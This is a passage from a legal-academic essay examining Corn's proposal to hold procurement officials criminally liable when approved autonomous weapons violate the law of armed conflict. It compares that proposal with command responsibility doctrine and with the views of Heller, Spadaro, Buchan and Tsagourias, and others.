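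Corn's premise that commanders will have little influence is harder to defend for weapons that already exist. Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a 2023 article defending autonomous weapons, describes Russia's Lancet drone. The Lancet can circle a chosen area and attack a preselected target without further human action, though a person normally supervises it. The Mark 46 torpedo has been in service since the 1960s. A helicopter crew that detects a submarine can drop one, which then searches for any submarine within range. Users of weapons like these may not know exactly what they will hit, but they set some combination of the area, the time and the type of target.

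Those settings can matter more than the software. Imagine a drone that hunts military trucks and mistakes one civilian truck in 500 for a target. A commander sends it over a desert road at three in the morning, when two civilian trucks are likely to pass. The chance that it attacks at least one of them is about 0.4%. Over a city highway at noon, with a thousand civilian trucks and no military ones, the chance is about 86%. The drone the developer supplied has the same error rate in both cases, but the commander's choice of where and when to use it determines how many civilians are exposed to that error.

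Corn could reply that he was writing about machines that reason like soldiers and might spend days in a town choosing what to do next. The initial settings would then have much less effect on what the machine does. But that makes the inversion a matter of degree, greater for longer and more open-ended missions. For the weapons that armies use now, the check before fielding has to provide the commander with the error rate and the conditions under which it holds, and the commander's choice of where to send the weapon remains a separate legal check.

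### Certification or control

Heller reaches a conclusion close to Corn's from a different starting point. Many critics want "meaningful human control" over each attack, meaning that a person understands the situation, has time to think and can call the attack off. Heller argues that people are bad at this, because operators tend to trust a reliable machine too much and can't keep up with a swarm. He cites an experiment by Perrin, Barnett and Walrath (1993), in which trained naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six simulated scenarios. The experienced officers showed the same biases as the novices.

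Heller prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Before the weapon goes into action, people choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers would. They do this away from the fighting, with time to deliberate. Corn moves the check because commanders can't influence the machine, while Heller moves it because people think better before a battle than during one. Heller's version works better for the Lancet, since the person who activates the weapon still takes part in the certification. His standard is also lower than Corn's, because the machine only has to match soldiers. Heller draws on several other chapters from the 2016 volume, but he doesn't cite Corn when arguing for certification.

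*Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo's 2025 reply to Heller, disputes the comparison on which this standard rests ("AWS" stands for autonomous weapon systems). States have not agreed on how many errors are tolerable, and statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. An accuracy rate also comes from a sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances, which was also a limit of the 1,500 trials.

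Bo doesn't cite Corn, but the objection is a bigger problem for Bo than for Heller, because Bo wants the machine to beat a benchmark that nobody has measured. The 0.2% in the example is invented because no measured figure exists. Heller reports estimates that misidentification caused 50% to 70% of civilian deaths in some recent wars, but those are shares of deaths and leave out the engagements in which soldiers identified the target correctly. Armies could fill part of the gap by putting soldiers and machines through the same simulated engagements. Until they do, a reviewer can't apply "better than a soldier" as a standard.

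Even then, Bo's other objection would remain. Targeting errors often come from people and machines together, so it makes little sense to score people and machines separately. People label the training data and decide what should count as suspicious. In one of Bo's examples, frequent changes of phone number help to mark somebody as a combatant. The software's output can also influence people's decisions. A source told *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by Lavender, an AI system that marks people as suspected fighters, and mostly just checked that the target was male. If Bo is right, reviewers should test the people and software together, as an army means to use them. Corn's review covers mainly the machine, and Heller's calm certifiers may already have built their own assumptions into it.

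### Buying faster

Both Corn and Heller assume that the period before fielding gives people time to be careful, but Goussac and Boulanin describe governments trying to shorten it. The Pentagon's Replicator program, announced in 2023, set out to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Britain's 2024 procurement model calls for delivering a "minimum deployable capability quickly" and improving it with experience. That approach is nearly the reverse of Corn's rule that a weapon must be proven before anyone fields it.

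The SIPRI report by Goussac and Boulanin doesn't cite Corn, but its recommendations fill some of the gaps in his safeguards. Goussac and Boulanin want states to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols, though like Corn they don't propose an error rate themselves. They also want governments to remain able to test suppliers' claims independently, using their own experts or outside evaluators they trust.

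Corn's scheme moves the burden of the legal check from the officer who uses a weapon to the official who buys it, but in Ukraine these can be the same person. Since 2025, Ukrainian military units have been able to buy equipment, including autonomous drones, directly from an online marketplace with more than a thousand products. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, but few details are public.

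## Procurement responsibility: who answers when the weapon breaks the law

To enforce his safeguards, Corn wants the official who approved an autonomous weapon to be criminally liable if it breaks the law of armed conflict because its approval process was inadequate. He calls this procurement responsibility and models it on command responsibility, under which a court can convict a superior for failing to prevent or punish war crimes by subordinates.

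### Command responsibility from Yamashita to the Rome Statute

The best-known early case is that of Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. His troops murdered thousands of civilians in Manila and elsewhere. American prosecutors charged him with failing to control his men, not with ordering the killings or even knowing about them. A military commission sentenced him to death, and in 1946 the US Supreme Court refused to intervene. Corn traces to this case the rule that commanders answer for crimes they "should have known" would happen, and notes that it has been controversial ever since.

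The modern version is Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, divide it into three main elements:

- The accused was a superior with effective control over the subordinates, meaning that he could in practice prevent or punish their crimes.
- He knew about the crimes or, if he was a military commander, should have known.
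- He failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them to the authorities.

The law is more lenient toward civilian superiors. Spadaro (2023) points out in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that they are responsible only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them.

Lawyers also disagree about what the superior is guilty of. Under the wording of Article 28, a colonel who ignores reports that his men are shooting prisoners is responsible for the shootings. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a milder view in one case, holding that such a commander is responsible for his own failure to act, in proportion to the gravity of the crimes.

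### Moving liability to the buyer

Corn argues that the doctrine should change because a threat of prison helps only if the person threatened can do something to prevent the crime. A commander who may go to prison for his soldiers' crimes has a reason to train them well and to punish early signs of brutality. He has no such influence over a machine whose reasoning other people settled before he received it, but the official who decides whether to field it can demand better tests or refuse to approve it.

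Corn admits that the existing doctrine of command responsibility "will not support the weight" of this change, since procurement officials rarely command anyone. He argues instead from the doctrine's purpose. Even in its broadest form, he says, it punishes a culpable failure to prevent foreseeable violations, and a procurement official can be guilty of that too.

Corn proposes holding the official who approved a weapon liable if the weapon caused a violation in service and the procurement process had been "objectively insufficient" to ensure compliance. He places this responsibility on the official rather than on technicians or legal advisers, and expects it to make officials cautious about what they approve.

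In footnote 38, Corn says that a commander who uses any weapon intending to break the law remains personally responsible for what follows. He says less about a commander who is careless, such as one who sends a robot approved for open country into a town. In the SIPRI report *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) suggest that using a weapon outside the conditions set by its legal review could help prove intent or knowledge.

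The proposal is harsher than it looks. Corn would judge procurement officials, many of whom are civilians, by what was objectively foreseeable. A civilian who carelessly approved a weapon would therefore face a stricter test than a civilian leader whose subordinates committed murder. Corn also says the official would "bear responsibility for the violation", which suggests a conviction for the war crime itself rather than for doing the job badly.

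### The argument from lawful combatants

Corn supports his proposal with the rules on who may fight, which he also uses to explain why deploying soldiers is lawful. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I defines a country's armed forces as organized groups under a command responsible for its subordinates' conduct. These forces must also have a disciplinary system that enforces the law of armed conflict. According to the official commentary, nobody could comply with the Protocol without discipline.

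Corn adds that a superior who risks prosecution has a reason to enforce that discipline. A weapon that makes decisions about killing needs someone with a similar responsibility. Since nobody in the field can shape its reasoning, Corn assigns that responsibility to the official who approved it.

This is a good argument for making someone answerable, but a weaker one for choosing the procurement official. A commander has authority over a soldier for as long as the soldier serves under him, so he can correct misconduct after it happens. A procurement official makes a decision and may have moved to another job by the time the weapon fires. His role is closer to that of an inspector who certifies a bridge. Inspectors can be criminally negligent too, and that would be a simpler basis for Corn's proposal than the law on combatants. Corn blurs the difference between commanders and procurement officials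 by calling the official "the procuring commander", six pages after saying that such officials rarely command.

### Four porters in a market

Suppose an army approves a ground robot for combat in populated areas, a task Corn uses as an example. A captain sends it into an enemy-held town, following every instruction in the manual. Near the market, the robot mistakes rolled carpets for rocket launchers and kills the four porters carrying them on their shoulders.

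In one version of the story, the testers never showed the robot anyone carrying a long load. An engineer warned about this in the test report, but the official approved the robot anyway to meet a delivery date.

Convicting anyone under existing international law is difficult. The relevant war crime in the Rome Statute is intentionally directing attacks against civilians, and the captain meant to attack fighters. Her colonel isn't liable under the usual reading of Article 28, because she committed no crime for which he could answer. A prosecutor might accuse the official of assisting a war crime, but the Rome Statute requires that he acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and he only wanted to deliver on time. National law might offer more options. Bo and colleagues note that some states criminalize some war crimes committed through negligence, and that others could use ordinary criminal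 law or disciplinary measures.

Corn's proposal would make the official liable. The process was inadequate, and the warning was in the file.

Now suppose the testers ran thousands of trials with people carrying carpets, pipes and ladders, and the robot passed. It fails in the market because low sunlight on a carpet's plastic wrapping creates a pattern that no competent tester would have thought to try. Nobody would be convicted under existing law, or under Corn's proposal, since the process was sound. The accountability gap that Human Rights Watch warned about remains, although, as Heller argues, honest human mistakes leave the same gap.

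Corn's wording is unclear about a case between these two. Suppose the official skipped most of the tests, but even a perfect program would have missed the problem with the wrapping. Read literally, Corn's formula makes the official liable, because it requires only a violation and an inadequate process. Elsewhere, Corn limits liability to "objectively foreseeable failures", which suggests the official would not be liable. A statute based on his proposal would have to specify whether liability requires that the inadequate process caused the deaths.

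### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

Buchan and Tsagourias would keep the commander liable. Their article is about cyber weapons such as Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and could not communicate with its operators once inside the plant. They argue that an autonomous weapon can count as a subordinate because it operates within a system of command, as soldiers do. They cite Corn's chapter in a footnote to this comparison but give his first name as Gary.

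Buchan and Tsagourias reach nearly the opposite of Corn's conclusion. They argue that the officials who authorize a weapon fall outside command responsibility because they have no effective control over it and no link to the particular crime. The commander must understand the weapon's limits, install available updates and make sure that somebody has tested it. Under this view, if the engineer's warning about long loads was available to the captain, she could be liable for the porters' deaths, while the official who ignored the warning would escape command responsibility.

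Command responsibility requires the robot to have committed a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest a machine might have the necessary knowledge, since it can register that an attack will destroy its target. But they prefer to drop the requirement of a guilty mind and treat the unlawful killing as enough. They compare the machine to a mentally impaired soldier who kills civilians. The soldier may have an excuse, but a commander who failed to stop him is still liable.

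Spadaro, a law professor at Utrecht, rejects both steps. She cites pages 222 to 224 of Corn's chapter for what responsible command means, including the duty to keep training soldiers. She also cites them for the point that commanders may have little influence over how an autonomous weapon behaves. She does not discuss procurement responsibility by name.

Her first argument is that command responsibility concerns relations between people. The International Criminal Court's signs of effective control include the power to promote and discipline members of the force, and even whether the leader represents their ideology. None of these makes sense for a robot. A commander can withdraw or replace a robot, but he can do the same with a rifle, which is not his subordinate. The doctrine also requires superiors to punish crimes or refer them to the authorities, but a commander cannot court-martial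 a machine.

Second, she argues that the subordinate must have committed, or been about to commit, a complete crime, including the guilty mind. She thinks the impaired soldier is a poor comparison, because excuses are exceptional among people, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind. The same requirement often protects the superior of a human operator, because there is no crime for the superior to answer for if the weapon's autonomy means that the operator had no criminal intent.

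Spadaro has the better reading of the current law. Buchan and Tsagourias have to remove or reinterpret several parts of the doctrine to fit a machine into it, and after that, calling the machine a subordinate adds little. Their list of what a careful commander should do is still useful, and much of it would also apply if the machine were treated only as a weapon.

### How far these objections reach Corn

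Corn can accept Spadaro's first argument, because he already concedes that present doctrine doesn't cover procurement officials. Her second argument is harder for him to answer. His proposal applies when a weapon "produces a LOAC violation", but Spadaro points out that the law binds people, so a weapon can't violate it. If the captain and the official both acted lawfully, it is unclear who committed the violation that triggers the official's liability. Corn could fix this by rewording the condition to refer to an attack that would have been unlawful if a soldier had knowingly carried it out.

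Spadaro also opposes changing the law. She warns that extending command responsibility to cases in which no human subordinate committed a crime would make whoever was supposedly in control liable for negligence, and would conflict with the principle of no punishment without fault. She thinks the doctrine already punishes some superiors too severely for what they did.

This objection applies only partly to Corn. He would convict an official for running a bad approval process, which is the official's own fault, and not merely for being in charge when something went wrong. But approving a robot without enough tests is very different from deliberately killing four porters, and under Corn's wording both could be given the same name. A separate offence of approving a weapon without adequate checks would avoid this. It would borrow from the milder view of command responsibility, which Buchan and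 Tsagourias also prefer.

Spadaro's discussion of repeated failures could improve Corn's proposal. She argues that after the first malfunction, the operator and her superior are "on notice". If they knowingly let a faulty weapon cause more unlawful harm, they may be criminally liable, so the superior might have to take the system out of service until engineers fix it. Corn ties the procurement official's liability to the original approval and doesn't discuss recalls. Yet the official may be the only person who hears about similar accidents in several units. A duty to withdraw a faulty weapon would give him continuing responsibility like a commander's.

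Spadaro prefers to keep a human in sufficient control of each weapon and directly responsible for what it does. Miller's *Command Responsibility* (2021) similarly uses the doctrine as a model for defining how much human control is meaningful. Forty-two states advocated "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, though Australia was not among them. If states insisted on such control, there would be fewer weapons of the kind that led Corn to look beyond the commander for someone to hold responsible.

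### Developers, reviewers and buyers

Other writers look for liability even earlier, among the people who build the weapon. Bo and colleagues identify several obstacles. Many teams may write the software and label the data, sometimes for different purposes, so investigators would struggle to find the person whose mistake caused the violation. The work may happen years before the war, making it hard to show the link to an armed conflict that a war crime requires. A prosecutor would also have to prove that the developer knew he was assisting a crime and, under the Rome Statute, acted for that purpose.

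Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, reports that the law professor Laurie Blank calls part of this problem "temporal accountability collapse". People make classification errors while training a system, and by the time someone dies, the link to the original mistake is hard to see.

The official Corn would hold responsible for approving the weapon is easier to identify than whoever made the mistake. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires senior officials to approve most of them, so an investigator could start with their signatures. The official may not have made the mistake, but he had the power to demand proof that the weapon worked. An army could still prevent anyone from being held responsible by spreading the decision over so many committees that no one person makes it.

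*AI Enabled Weapons*, a one-page abstract by Jenks and Roff, comes closest to Corn's position. They propose "acquisition accountability", under which acquisition officials "and not the commander" would be criminally liable for objectively foreseeable violations by an approved weapon. The abstract doesn't mention Corn, but its description of command responsibility is similar to his, and Jenks had written a textbook with him. They also want the people who review and validate the weapon to be accountable for their diligence, whereas Corn focuses on the official who makes the decision. They add that armies must train commanders widely enough for their peers to judge whether a particular use was reasonable. This fills a gap in Corn's account, which says little about careless commanders.

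Using procurement to control military AI has gained support, but that support does not necessarily extend to criminal liability. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement*, from a 2026 series, urges states to use procurement alongside weapons reviews and calls procurement "far less discussed". The institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC* calls it unrealistic to expect every commander to understand how AI systems work, and suggests that the systems' unpredictability may make traditional command responsibility unfair. Corn has a similar reason for looking beyond commanders.

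In his chapter on liability and riskless warfare in the 2016 volume, Pablo Kalmanovitz points out that a state that fights with machines may have little incentive to prosecute its own people, even if the law can identify someone to blame, since its soldiers are safe and the victims are usually foreigners. Corn's proposal depends heavily on such prosecutions, because most of the evidence about an approval process would be in the files of the ministry that ran it.

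### Errors nobody could foresee

The porters killed because of sunlight on plastic wrapping are the hardest case for every version of criminal liability. Bo and colleagues say the law can't hold a person criminally responsible for effects he could not foresee. But they also describe the theory of "normal accidents", that complex, tightly connected systems will eventually fail in ways their designers didn't anticipate. So an official may know that accidents will happen without being able to predict any particular one.

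If the robot attacks the wrong person once in 500 engagements, the invented error rate used earlier for soldiers, the official should expect about 20 wrongful attacks in 10,000 engagements. If that makes the attacks "objectively foreseeable", the official is liable for approving a robot as reliable as a soldier. Corn can't intend this, because he accepts some risk. The phrase has to mean errors that an adequate process would have prevented or that exceed an accepted rate. Corn never sets that rate, so a judge would have to decide after the deaths what the official should have required when approving the robot.

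In her chapter in the volume, Neha Jain looks for new forms of individual liability that might cover unpredictable errors. Bo and colleagues cite her for the view that a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon resembles a commander's relationship with a soldier, and Spadaro lists her among writers who would adapt command responsibility to machines. Such changes could make more people liable, but Spadaro's objection about fault becomes stronger the further they extend to errors nobody could have predicted.

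Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that if nobody can reliably understand how a weapon will behave in a given setting, using it there is unlawful, and the chain of command is morally culpable for authorizing it. This argument applies to a robot that behaves erratically in tests, but not to one that passed thousands of trials with no sign of being unpredictable.

Hin-Yan Liu's chapter distinguishes two kinds of responsibility, roughly, doing one's job properly and answering for the harm that results. The official who ignored the engineer failed in the first kind. The official whose testers missed the wrapping did his job, but four people still died. Corn would punish only failures that lead to a violation. An official as reckless as the first, but whose robot never encountered a porter, would go unpunished, although he deserves much the same blame and there is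 as much reason to deter him.

Besides criminal punishment, a state can answer for a death by paying compensation. Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should do this for "war torts", serious violations involving autonomous weapons, even when no individual is criminally at fault. Such a rule could give the porters' families a claim against the state in the case where Corn's proposal leaves nobody to prosecute.
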